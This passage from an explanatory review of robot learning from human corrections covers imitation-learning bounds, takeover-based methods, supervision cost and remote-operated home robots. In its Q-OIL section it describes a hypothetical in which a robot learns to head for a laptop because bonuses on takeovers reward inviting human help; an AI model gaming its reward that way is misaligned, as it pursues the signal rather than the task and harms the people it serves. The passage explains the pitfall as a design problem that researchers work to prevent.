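$R$ is the most points a trip can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The older bound for copying has an extra factor of $H$. If the fraction on the right is about 0.01 and both $R$ and $H$ are 100, the older bound is 100 and the new one is 8, or about 1 without its constant factor. Under the new bound, plain copying has roughly the same guarantee as learning from a live teacher.

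The proof works with whole trips instead of single steps. Until the policy first departs from the demonstrator, the two pass through the same states, so the chance that the policy departs somewhere on a trip is the same whether it is measured on the demonstrator's trips or the policy's own. The older analysis picked up its factor of $H$ in moving from one set of states to the other, and this argument makes the same move without adding that factor. Training with the log loss keeps the chance of a departure low, however long the trip is.

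This result assumes that one network chooses the action at every step, as in nearly all robot policies. If each step had its own policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $H$, the squared term would return, and a live teacher would help wherever mistakes are easy to fix. With a shared network, a live teacher may not help much even when mistakes are easy to fix. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and $\mu = 1$ in which no method, with or without a live teacher, can improve on the new bound by more than a constant factor.

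They also assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state and that the network can represent this behavior exactly. People carrying mugs meet neither condition. They pass the laptop on the left one day and on the right the next, and they notice things the cameras miss. When the demonstrator varies, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the trip's length, even with a live teacher. When the network can't represent the demonstrator, some versions of the old penalty return, and Foster and colleagues leave open how much a live teacher would then help. Their experiments supported the theory in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where longer tasks did not make copying worse. But the demonstrators were neural networks, and each learner had the same architecture as its demonstrator.

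One of their examples favours the live teacher. In this two-step task, the demonstrator's first move is very complicated, but any mistake in it is easy to fix at the second step. A policy trained only on demonstrations has to learn the complicated move, whereas DAgger can learn just the fix. They call the example somewhat contrived, but robots often face similar tasks. People pick up a mug in dozens of ways, depending on the handle, the level of the coffee and the clutter around it, while straightening a mug already in the gripper is much simpler.

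### Counting the cost of each answer

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reopened the question by changing what they count. Foster and colleagues compared methods by the number of whole trips that a person demonstrates or labels. Li and Zhang count single states, and let an answer given live cost $C$ times as much as one step of a demonstration. Their version of DAgger runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the trip, asks the person what to do there, and updates the policy at once. With $N$ answers, its shortfall is at most about

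$$\frac{\mu H \log B}{N}$$

where $B$ is the number of candidate policies. For the same money an engineer could buy $CN$ steps of demonstrations, or $CN/H$ whole trips, and copying those has a bound of about

$$\frac{R H \log B}{C N}$$

The live teacher has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. On a 100-point trip where a mistake loses one point, a live answer is worth paying for until it costs about 100 times as much as a demonstrated step. If a mistake can lose 50 points, the limit falls to about twice the cost of a demonstrated step. Easy recovery from mistakes therefore favours the live teacher, provided that people label single states rather than whole trips.

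In the worst case, neighbouring states on a trip are so alike that a hundred answers from one trip are worth little more than one. Li and Zhang's method spreads its answers over a hundred trips, but their count leaves out the time the robot spends running those trips and the time of whoever watches it. They leave takeovers to later work. In a takeover, a person labels many states at once by steering for a short stretch, which may take less effort than answering for each state.

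In four simulated movement tasks, with trained networks as the teachers, their method often needed far fewer answers than copying. With half as many answers, it matched or beat copying on several tasks, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones. They also analyse a hybrid that starts with demonstrations and adds live answers later, and show that its guarantee is not much worse than that of either source alone. Most robot companies have demonstrations before they have a robot worth correcting, so this is probably their most useful result.

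### Combining takeovers with the robot's own practice

RECAP, the method Amin and colleagues used for their espresso and laundry robots, trains the policy on demonstrations, takeovers and the robot's own attempts. A person records whether each attempt succeeded.

From these records, the engineers train a *value function*, a second network that estimates from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. They use it to judge each of the robot's actions by what happened over the following second, which is 50 steps:

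$$A = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Each step has a reward $r$ of −1, and $V(o_t)$ is minus the estimated number of steps remaining when the cameras show $o_t$. Suppose the estimate is 400 steps. If it falls to 340 a second later, the robot has made 60 steps of progress in 50 steps, and $A$ is −50 − 340 + 400 = 10. If it falls only to 370, $A$ is −20. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as good.

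They then retrain the policy on all the data, with a short text label marking each action as good or bad. Actions from takeovers always get the good label, whatever the value function would have given them. When the robot goes back to work, they always set the label to "good". The bad actions are still useful in training because they teach the network what the label means.

| Task | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with takeovers | Result |
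|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Over 90% success after one round, 50% more items per hour after two |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 450 | 287 | Items per hour more than doubled, success below 90% |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Drinks per hour more than doubled, success above 90% |
| Box assembly | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Boxes per hour fell in round one and doubled in round two, with about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

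Amin and colleagues compare these results with those of the same model after training on demonstrations alone. People took over at some point in 51% of the new espresso attempts, 39% of the varied laundry attempts and 37.5% of the box attempts. These percentages count whole attempts, so people presumably controlled a smaller share of the motion.

The first row is the most informative about takeovers because the robot improved a good deal without any. Amin and colleagues explain that the robot had become nearly as fast as the people supervising it, which made it hard to correct. In another test, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. That result is harder to interpret because they say in one place that the test used no takeovers and in another that it used 658 attempts with corrections.

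The paper gives several reasons why corrections alone can improve a robot only so far. Taking over interrupts the robot's motion, and even experts don't do it equally well every time. People also can't use takeovers to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Takeovers are good for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not have found itself, and practice improves the rest. In a later version of the paper, the laundry robot did worse when its training data left out its own attempts. But that test used the T-shirt task, for which no takeovers had been collected, so the result supports practice over demonstrations alone and doesn't show how much takeovers help.

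### How good people's takeovers are

RECAP's fixed label and HG-DAgger both assume that the person's action is good. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, and together they recorded about 200,000 steps, around 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers then trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function to score the people's and the robot's actions.

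People took over when the robot's progress stalled. Its action at the moment of a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, but it had recently moved little or no closer to the goal. A rule that predicts a takeover whenever recent progress falls below a threshold caught 60.6% of the takeovers in held-out test data, and 17.5% of its predictions were right. A rule based on how bad the robot's current action was caught 44.9%, and 11.4% of its predictions were right. Stalled progress is the better signal, though still a weak one. This result is consistent with Wang and Fitzgerald's finding that a steady decline predicts the moment of a correction.

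The delay between a mistake and its correction affects what the robot can learn. Amin and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket of an espresso machine, at the wrong angle but struggles only when it tries to insert it. If somebody takes over at that point, the correction shows how to recover from a bad grasp, but the grasp stays in the data uncorrected. A value function can attribute some of the later difficulty to the grasp, which plain copying can't do.

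After people took control, their actions were often no better than the robot's. The human action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where 50% would mean no advantage. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that, on average, a demonstrated action left 1.91 times as many steps to the goal as the best action in the same state, while a takeover action left 3.16 times as many. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up farther from the goal than it started.

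Those numbers probably make people look somewhat worse than they are. The scores come from a learned value function that rewards only speed, so a person who first lifts the mug well clear of the clutter loses points for being careful. The participants also steered with a small desktop controller while watching two camera views on a screen, which is harder than pushing a real arm. But the comparison with demonstrations is fairer because they were scored the same way, and takeovers still scored well below them.

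People and robots also used different solutions, such as grasping an object from opposite sides. If the robot has learned to pass the laptop on the left and the person keeps steering it to the right, a simple policy trained to copy both paths may average them and go straight over the keyboard.

### How far to trust the person's action

Teegavarapu and colleagues use a version of reinforcement learning in which every action taken during a takeover earns a small bonus $b$ on top of the reward for finishing the task. The robot therefore tries the kinds of action that people chose, but keeps them only if they help it finish.

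The difficulty is that reinforcement learning passes rewards backwards, so that an action gets credit for what follows it. Suppose the bonus is 0.5, each step back in time multiplies credit by 0.9, and a takeover lasts ten steps. The action just before the takeover would collect about 2.9 in credit from the bonuses, against a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee. The robot would learn to head for the laptop, because heading for the laptop brings help. To prevent this, the method trains two estimates of how good an action is, with these targets:

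$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s', a'), \qquad y_{\text{opt}} = r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

$r$ is the ordinary reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor of 0.9, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The policy follows $Q_{\text{opt}}$, which includes the bonus for the present step only, because its estimate of future reward comes from $Q_{\text{task}}$. Each takeover action receives the 0.5 bonus, but the drift that led to the takeover receives none. As takeovers become rarer, they make up less of the data, so the bonus fades out by itself. The method also trains the policy to copy the person's actions, but gives this objective a low weight.

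When four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks, this method beat other methods, including HG-DAgger, and needed fewer takeovers. On a real arm, with one supervisor and three tasks, its success rates were 10–50% higher than the alternatives. The researchers also applied it to a pretrained model on tasks that require two arms. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the next-best method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube successfully in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the next-best method.

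Plain copying is still a reasonable choice if the takeovers are good. HG-DAgger, which uses plain copying, was competitive when Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the person with a simulated teacher that never failed. Their method kept its lead as the teacher got worse.

Takeovers are likely to be worst on humanoid robots, because the operator has to match the robot's whole body and both hands. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers from XPENG Robotics and three universities paused a humanoid when it was about to fail. An operator in a headset and motion-capture gear then matched its pose as closely as possible and took control. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hands back at first. The researchers therefore divide each takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage, with a penalty of 500 points at the boundary between them. The value function rates everything before the boundary,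 including the operator's fumbling, as though the attempt had failed.

They also train the value function to predict closer to the best outcomes in the data than to the average. The squared error has weight $\tau$ when the value estimate is too low and $1-\tau$ when it is too high. Suppose two recoveries from similar positions took 100 and 300 steps. An ordinary average predicts 200 steps, while $\tau = 0.9$ predicts 120. A recovery that takes 150 steps is better than the first estimate but worse than the second, so with $\tau = 0.9$ the robot learns mainly from the quickest recoveries.

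Over three rounds of practice and takeovers with *ROVE*, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the takeovers directly, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot learned the operators' hesitation. This is the clearest evidence on a real robot that training on poor corrections can be worse than training on none. *ROVE* also did better on average than RECAP, though the comparison comes from the *ROVE* paper itself and covers two tasks.

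A person's correction can also be reliable in one direction and careless in another. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, leave the pretrained model unchanged and train a small network that adjusts its actions. Another network predicts how a person would have corrected each action and how much such corrections vary. The adjusted action $a$ then has to stay close to the predicted correction $\hat a$, with closeness measured separately in each of $D$ directions of movement:

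$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose people lower the mug by about 2 centimetres, with a spread $\sigma$ of 0.5, but move it sideways by 0 to 6 centimetres, with a spread of 3. An action that misses the predicted height by 1 centimetre adds 4 to the sum, while one that misses the predicted sideways position by 1 centimetre adds 0.11. The robot therefore has to stay close to the predicted height but can find the best sideways position by trial and error.

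This method succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 38.8% for the pretrained model and 57.5% for RLT, which uses corrections without weighing them. RLT lowered the pretrained model's success at plugging in a phone charger from 90.0% to 58.3% in the training time allowed, and it needed about three times as much data to reach 96.7%. People still had to intervene often even with the new method, with an intervention rate of 65.3% for aligning a cloth.

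This approach treats consistent corrections as reliable, but they aren't always. If everyone who lowers the mug also tips it slightly, the robot has to keep the tilt.

| Method | What happens to the person's action | Where it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The policy copies it | The robot also learns hesitation and detours |
| RECAP | It always gets the good label, alongside the robot's own rated attempts | Poor takeovers count as good |
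| BEE | The policy stays close to it in directions where corrections agree | People may share the same bad habit |
| ROVE | A value function rates it, and the first stage of the takeover counts as failure | The ratings may be wrong |
| Q-OIL | It earns a small bonus, and the task reward decides in the end | The robot needs more trial and error |

The results can't be used to rank these methods, because the developers tested them on different robots and tasks. But they suggest that the choice depends on how well people take over from the particular robot, which an engineer can measure. For the mug arm, operators could control some trips from the start, beginning at positions where earlier takeovers began. The engineer could then compare how long the coffee takes to arrive on those trips and after mid-motion takeovers. If the times are similar, copying the takeovers is simple and probably good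 enough. If takeovers are much slower, as they were for the eight participants, the robot needs a value function or a reward to separate the useful actions from the rest.

The engineer then also needs someone to record which attempts succeeded and put the mug back after each one, which adds to the work of supervision. After each round of retraining, someone should test the tasks the robot could already do, because a policy that has learned to avoid the laptop may have become worse at finding the handle.

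## Organising supervision and estimating its cost

A café owner can't plan staffing from the share of attempts in which somebody took over from the robot, because that figure leaves out how long each takeover lasted and how long somebody watched the robot between takeovers.

### The four parts of correction burden

Besides watching, deciding and correcting, the correction burden includes switching back to other work. For one robot over one hour, the total is

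$$T = W + n\,(d + c + s)$$

$W$ is the time spent watching between corrections, $n$ is the number of corrections, and $d$, $c$ and $s$ are the average times for deciding, correcting and switching back.

If the mug arm needs 12 corrections an hour and each takes 40 seconds, correcting takes 8 minutes of that hour. A person who also has to spot the problems must watch for the other 52 minutes, so supervision takes the full hour. Halving the number of corrections would then save that person no time.

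Now suppose the arm calls for help every time it has a problem, so the person can do other work between calls. Each call takes the person 30 seconds beyond the correction itself, to see what has gone wrong and to find their place again afterwards. Twelve 70-second calls take 14 minutes of each hour, so one person can cover at most four arms.

Even four arms per person is optimistic, because several may need help at once. Each arm occupies the person for 14 minutes of each hour, so with two arms, about a quarter of the calls come while the person is busy with the other arm. With four arms, roughly 70% of calls come while the person is busy, and customers have to wait for their coffee. Two or three arms would be safer.

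The 30 seconds also depends on when the call comes. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people at computers worked more slowly, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted mid-task instead of at a natural break. An arm that can put the mug down and wait for such a break therefore disrupts its supervisor's work less than one that needs an answer at once.

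### What people miss when they watch

These savings depend on the arm detecting its own problems. Where it can't, someone has to watch it, and people can miss problems too.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm whenever they saw fit. Half of them supervised a competent arm, which would have got 75% of its attempts right without help, and the other half supervised one that would have got 25% right. In half of the planned failures the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes entirely.

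The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more for each success. This gave people a reason to pay attention, but the arm actually followed preset paths and everyone received the full amount. The researchers also varied the arm's path, which went straight to the target, exaggerated its direction so that people could guess the target early, or misled them by first heading somewhere else. Ten people saw each combination.

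The researchers report the reverse of what they expected. They had expected people to trust the competent arm, and so to step in late and miss some of its mistakes, and to interfere needlessly with the incompetent one.

| | Incompetent arm | Competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Good attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Average time of the first correction, straight path | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
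| Share of the path still to go at that point | 4.6% | 14.2% |

The difference in timing was similar for the exaggerated path, and the type of path had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether to step in. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

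But the published figures are inconsistent. With the incompetent arm, 48 of a person's 64 attempts would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Someone who misses 11.3% of the failures leaves about 5 of them alone, along with nearly all of the 16 good attempts. About 26% of the attempts that people left alone should therefore have been failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the competent arm, the same calculation gives 1% and the paper reports 7.1%. If the labels on the two groups were swapped, the calculation would give about 4% and 9%, much closer to the reported figures. But then people would have missed more of the competent arm's mistakes, as the researchers first expected. The direction of the effect is uncertain until somebody checks the original data.

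On either reading, one group missed about one in nine of the corrections it should have made, even though watching was its only job and its members believed that money depended on it. A barista who watches the arm while serving customers will probably miss more. Wang and colleagues point out that missed corrections are worse for learning than needless ones. A needless correction still shows the robot a proper way to do the task, but a robot that treats the absence of correction as approval will learn from a missed one that its failure was acceptable.

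Terashima and colleagues' robot waiter had the same problem. It took and delivered orders in a mock restaurant, where customers could press a single button on a tablet if something went wrong. Of 50 orders, 35 went right without a press, 8 were recovered after a customer pressed the button, and 7 failed without anyone pressing it. Some customers hadn't noticed the mistake, although they were at an event where people watched the robot closely.

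Experience helps supervisors choose when and how to correct a robot more than it helps them react quickly. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to go to, and the researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered. Novices stepped in earliest, usually because the robot had stopped moving, while more experienced people waited to see whether it would free itself.

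Help from novices did not produce a statistically significant increase in the ground the robot covered compared with working alone, while help from the other two groups did. In one of the tunnels, the robot did better without anyone's help. Novices were still about as confident as the experienced operators (7.0 against 6.8 out of 10, among the 19 people who answered). Only five participants were experienced, so the comparison is rough. Still, an owner who assigns new staff to watch the arm may pay for their time without improving its performance.

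Most of the 27 participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to work out when it needed help.

### Robots that call for help

The simplest way to make a robot call for help is a fixed rule. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. It compared this rule with a neural network that estimates how much progress the robot will make alone and how much a person's help would add. The network learned when to call from 134 simulated runs, earning a higher reward when a call led to useful help and losing a point when the robot would have managed anyway. In use, it called mainly when it predicted little progress without help, and it called more often when it expected help to be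 more useful.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions, one with no alerts, one with fixed-rule alerts and one with learned alerts. During each session, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had found. The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean a heavier load.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned |
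|---|---|---|---|
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Area explored, m² | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |

The differences between the learned alerts and the fixed rule were statistically significant except in the last row. Workload fell modestly, by less than a quarter, from no alerts to learned ones. Part of the workload came from the photographs, and no alert could reduce that part.

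The share of useful alerts affects how many mug arms one person can cover. If only 63% of an arm's calls were useful, it would have to call 19 times an hour to get its 12 corrections. The seven wasted calls, at 30 seconds each, would raise the hourly total from 14 minutes to 17.5, and one person could cover three arms instead of four. At 47%, the total would be nearly 21 minutes and one person could cover two.

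Frequent calls can take up much of a person's time even when each is quick to deal with. The learned system called 10.7 times in ten minutes, and the robot was moving again 11 seconds after each call, which adds up to about two minutes. If the person also needed 30 seconds after each call to get back into other work, the total would be over seven minutes out of ten.

Both kinds of alert detect a robot that is stuck. An arm that carries coffee smoothly over a keyboard isn't stuck, so neither would have alerted anyone. *ThriftyDAgger*, a 2022 version of DAgger, uses broader criteria. It hands control to a person when the situation looks unlike the training data or when failure looks likely, and it keeps the number of handovers within a set limit. A laptop would probably trigger a handover if the training data contained none, but might not if laptops had often appeared there beside empty mugs.

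A second program can also take over much of the supervisor's job. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, train an arm by trial and error while a separate agent decides what controls it. The agent can leave the arm to the policy that is still learning, steer it back towards a recorded demonstration, or run a program written for the task. The program can, for example, reopen the gripper and try again after it has closed on nothing. In simplified form, the agent's reward for each choice is

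$$R = \text{task reward} - c_{\text{help}} - c_{\text{time}}\,\min(k/K,\,1)$$

where $c_{\text{help}}$ is a charge for using either kind of help, $k$ is how many steps the choice lasted, and $c_{\text{time}}$ and $K$ set the charge for taking long. Suppose success is worth 1, help costs 0.1 and the time charge is negligible. Early in training, the policy succeeds 30% of the time and the written program 90%. The program is then worth 0.8 and the policy 0.3, so the agent runs the program. Once the policy succeeds 85% of the time, it is worth more than the program, and the agent leaves it in control. The agent can only find this out by letting the policy try, so it regularly sets aside stretches without help and lengthens them when they go well.

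On five real tasks, a person controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps with the new method, compared with 54% with an existing method in which an operator makes the corrections. The new method also had a higher final success rate, 89.7% compared with 83.7%. In one task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

Across all five, however, automatic help still controlled the arm for about 55% of the steps. On the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried removing the written program, success fell to zero. Much of the reduction in human corrections therefore came from a specification that somebody had prepared for each task. A person also remained available to take over for safety, so somebody presumably still had to watch the arm for the 29 to 131 minutes of training.

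### What different corrections convey

The time a correction takes, and how much the robot can learn from it, depend on how people make it.

| Way of correcting | What the person does | What it conveys well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Stands within reach and presses the arm | Height, speed and posture | Which object mattered, and why |
| Remote takeover | Steers the motion with special equipment, after training | A complete solution, including the grip | Which part of the motion mattered |
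| Sentence | Puts the problem or the remedy into words | Reasons, conditions and rules | Exact distances and forces |
| Moving an object | Rearranges the scene while the robot repeats its motion | Which object matters, and in what state | How the arm itself should move |
| Sketch or point | Draws on the camera image | Where the gripper should go | Reasons, and finger movements |
| Button | Presses once | That something is wrong | What is wrong |

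Pushes are quick and need no equipment, but someone has to be within reach of the arm. Wang and colleagues found that harder pushes tended to be more precise, which supports the learning rules' assumption that people trade effort against accuracy. But the link was weak, and it was weaker when an incompetent arm exaggerated its movements than when it took the straight path.

By moving objects, a person can express preferences that they can't express by pushing the robot's arm, such as that a cup standing on the table should stay away from the laptop. Ngui and colleagues have built a virtual-reality version in which the person can also swap an empty cup for a full one, to show that the coffee is what matters, without risking a spill. But each repeat of a 15-second trip takes another 15 seconds of the person's time.

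A remote takeover gives the robot the most detail but demands the most from the person. The eight operators in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study often did no better than the robot they were correcting. In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the need for trained operators and special hardware. The user draws a line on the camera image, marks a point or gives a rough direction, and a small model turns that into a draft motion. The draft then has to fit what the robot's own policy has learned about grasping and moving.

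Many robot policies generate motion by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The system uses this process by adding noise to the draft and letting the policy remove it. With a little noise, the result stays close to the draft. With full noise, the draft disappears and the policy acts as if nobody had drawn anything. The system raises the share of noise with each new stretch of motion, for example from 20% to 40% to 60%, so the sketch has the most influence at first and less as the motion continues.

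Across three policies, the robot moved as the person had indicated after at least 97% of the prompts. After a five-minute introduction, six newcomers each made five attempts at getting the robot to put bread in a toaster. They did about as well as experienced users but had to step in more often. Zou and colleagues explain that experienced users see failures coming and prevent them.

Words are the best way to explain why a correction is needed. In Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, a large language model writes a program for the robot from an instruction. When the program fails, the person says what to do differently, for example "grasp the cup a little more to the left". The model rewrites the program and saves the lesson as a rule, which it reads before writing later programs.

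After an expert gave at most five corrections per task, the robot succeeded in an average of 81% of trials across eight tasks. When another AI model wrote the corrections instead, the average was 38%. People had some knowledge that the model couldn't get from the images. They could see at once that the gripper was letting go too high above the table, and they knew that a baseball slips if the gripper closes quickly.

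The button gives the robot the least information and takes the user the least effort. In Terashima and colleagues' restaurant, a language model worked out the mistake from the order and the list of steps so far. The robot's success rate rose from 55% to 86% after they added the button, but the button accounts for only part of the improvement. It rescued 8 of the 50 orders, and without those the rate would still have been 70%. Customers who had the button also reported less anxiety about the robot (2.2 on a five-point scale, against 3.1), even though few of them pressed it. Different people took part in the two rounds and only a minority answered the questionnaire, so this difference may partly reflect who replied.

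A push is enough to correct the mug arm when its height is wrong and the user is standing beside it. A sentence explaining the correction is better when the reason would also apply at other tables.

### When specification would be cheaper

Suppose an engineer could specify the café's requirements in 80 hours. Without that work, the staff spend 10 hours on corrections in the first week, and the time then falls by a fraction $f$ each week. Over a long deployment, the corrections add up to

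$$10 + 10(1-f) + 10(1-f)^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{f}$$

If the weekly time spent on correction falls by 20% each week, it totals 50 hours, less than the 80 hours specification takes. If it falls by 10% each week, it totals 100 hours, and specification takes less time. The two are equal at 12.5%. A short deployment favours correction, because even at 10% staff don't reach 80 hours until the sixteenth week.

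The cost also depends on who does the work. If an engineer costs three times as much per hour as a member of the café's staff, 80 hours of specification cost as much as 240 hours of correction, and correction is cheaper in both cases.

Zou and colleagues provide some evidence on how fast corrections fall. They retrained three policies on the attempts that people had steered. After two or three rounds, the average number of prompts per attempt at the toaster task fell from 2.60 to 0.47. With one policy on three different tasks, it fell from 2.86 to 1.60, or roughly 18–25% a round. An owner who retrained weekly at that pace would exceed the 12.5% break-even rate. But these were laboratory tasks that stayed the same between rounds, and the counts leave out the time people spent watching and the work of retraining.

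A café gets new cups, new tables and a new menu over time, and each change may require corrections that nobody has made before. If this adds one hour a week, then with the 20% fall the total is about 50 hours plus one for every week of use. It passes 80 hours at around week 30 and keeps growing.

A specification also goes out of date, so a fair comparison includes the engineer's revisions. If those take half an hour a week, correction stays cheaper until about week 60. If they take an hour, correction is always cheaper. In a long deployment, the cost of handling each new situation therefore matters more than the cost of the first few weeks.

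The rules saved by Chen and colleagues' system are valuable because learning that carries over to new situations reduces the continuing need for supervision. Six people first taught their robot to stand a cup upright on a table, then asked it to stand a box upright on a shelf. With the rules from the first task, the robot needed 0.83 corrections per trial on the second, compared with 4.67 without them, and three of the six people made no corrections.

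In a separate test without any corrections on the second task, the robot succeeded for four of the six people when it had their rules and for none when it didn't. Both failures with the rules were among the three people who had made only one correction on the first task. If the robot's first grasp worked, nobody corrected it, so the library had no rule to use when the same grasp later failed. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but this cause is plausible and would affect any system that learns only from failures people see.

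The break-even point also changes substantially if somebody has to watch the robot. A person who watches for 40 hours a week uses up the 80 hours in two weeks, however few corrections they make. Specification saves that time only if people trust the specified robot enough to let it run unsupervised.

### Remote operators in people's homes

In the summer of 2026, the San Francisco start-up Tau Robotics began offering home cleaning by humanoid robot at $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, said AI can't yet fully control a humanoid, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). A person operates the robot from a central location with some help from AI. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the operators wear virtual-reality goggles, and people still mostly direct the robot where to vacuum.

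How much help the robot needs depends on the chore. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek account of a Reuters story, lists loading the dishwasher, making beds and scrubbing the toilet among the jobs that need a remote operator. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that by November a co-founder was saying the robot could vacuum and mop without human help.

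The company had then completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. On the magazine reporter's first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. The co-founder said heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment, which the robot depended on.

Tau's margin on a cleaning depends on how many robots each operator can cover. If an operator costs Tau $25 an hour and runs one robot, a $30 cleaning would leave $5 towards the van, the company's other costs and the robot, which CBS News says costs $50,000 to make. At that rate, paying off the robot alone would take 10,000 hours of cleaning. If one operator could cover four robots, $23.75 would be left. Tau has since raised its price to $100 for a single visit, or $60 for a weekly one with two robots. Koch expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029.

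1X, which makes a $20,000 home humanoid called NEO, offers remote operation as a feature. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that when NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner books a session with a 1X employee and grants them access by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the employee is in control. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that NEO probably can't do tasks longer than about 30 seconds on its own.

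Booking sessions keeps human time down because nobody at the company has to watch the robot between them. But the owner then has to notice any mistakes the robot makes on its own.

Remote help also lets strangers see into people's homes. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners bar the robot from certain rooms. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces doesn't hide letters on the table, and that the robot can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter. Tau uses video from customers' homes to train its AI. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told CBS News that the cameras could pick up receipts and bills. Someone in the room can correct a robot by pushing it or speaking to it, without an outside operator, but a system that sends camera images to a remote model raises similar privacy questions.

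The work is also demanding for the operators. The Los Angeles Times reports that Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day steering robot arms to pour the same cup of coffee hundreds of times to produce training data. Flores says that the repetition can cause some discomfort and that the work takes more thought than people assume.

Companies are already moving such work to places with lower wages. Gatsby, another cleaning service, had an operator in Mexico clean an American home, and Tutor Intelligence trains its factory robots with operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston. Lower wages make each hour of correction cheaper, so an owner's bill can fall even when the robot needs as much help as before.

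The reports on Tau and 1X don't say how often their operators take over or for how long, and the laboratory figures use different units. Amin and colleagues count attempts with at least one takeover, Lin and colleagues count the share of steps under human control, and Zou and colleagues count prompts per attempt. Suppose someone steers the mug for three seconds on every second trip, and each trip lasts 15 seconds. The same arm would then need help on 50% of attempts, for 10% of the time, with 0.5 corrections per attempt. None of the three measures includes time spent watching the robot. Anyone choosing a robot should ask the seller how often it calls for help per hour of work, how many minutes of human control it needs in that hour, and how many robots each operator actually looks after.

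## Preventing harm before a correction arrives

Even a supervisor who watches constantly can correct a robot only after it has started to make a mistake. The harm the robot does depends largely on how far it moves before the correction arrives.

### How far the arm moves before it stops

Suppose the arm is carrying the mug at 0.5 metres a second when it turns towards the laptop by mistake. The times below are assumptions for an alert person standing beside the arm.

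| Step | Time | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| The person notices the error | 0.4 s | 20 cm |
| The person decides to step in | 0.3 s | 15 cm |
| The person takes control | 0.3 s | 15 cm |
| The arm brakes at 2 m/s² | 0.25 s | 6 cm |
| Total | 1.25 s | 56 cm |

The robot travels half a metre during the one second of human delay. Harder braking would shorten the stopping distance by at most 6 centimetres, and it could itself cause the spill. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of the coffee by about 12 degrees, which raises it 8 millimetres at the edge of an 8-centimetre-wide mug, and sloshing adds more. At 5 m/s² the rise is 2 centimetres.

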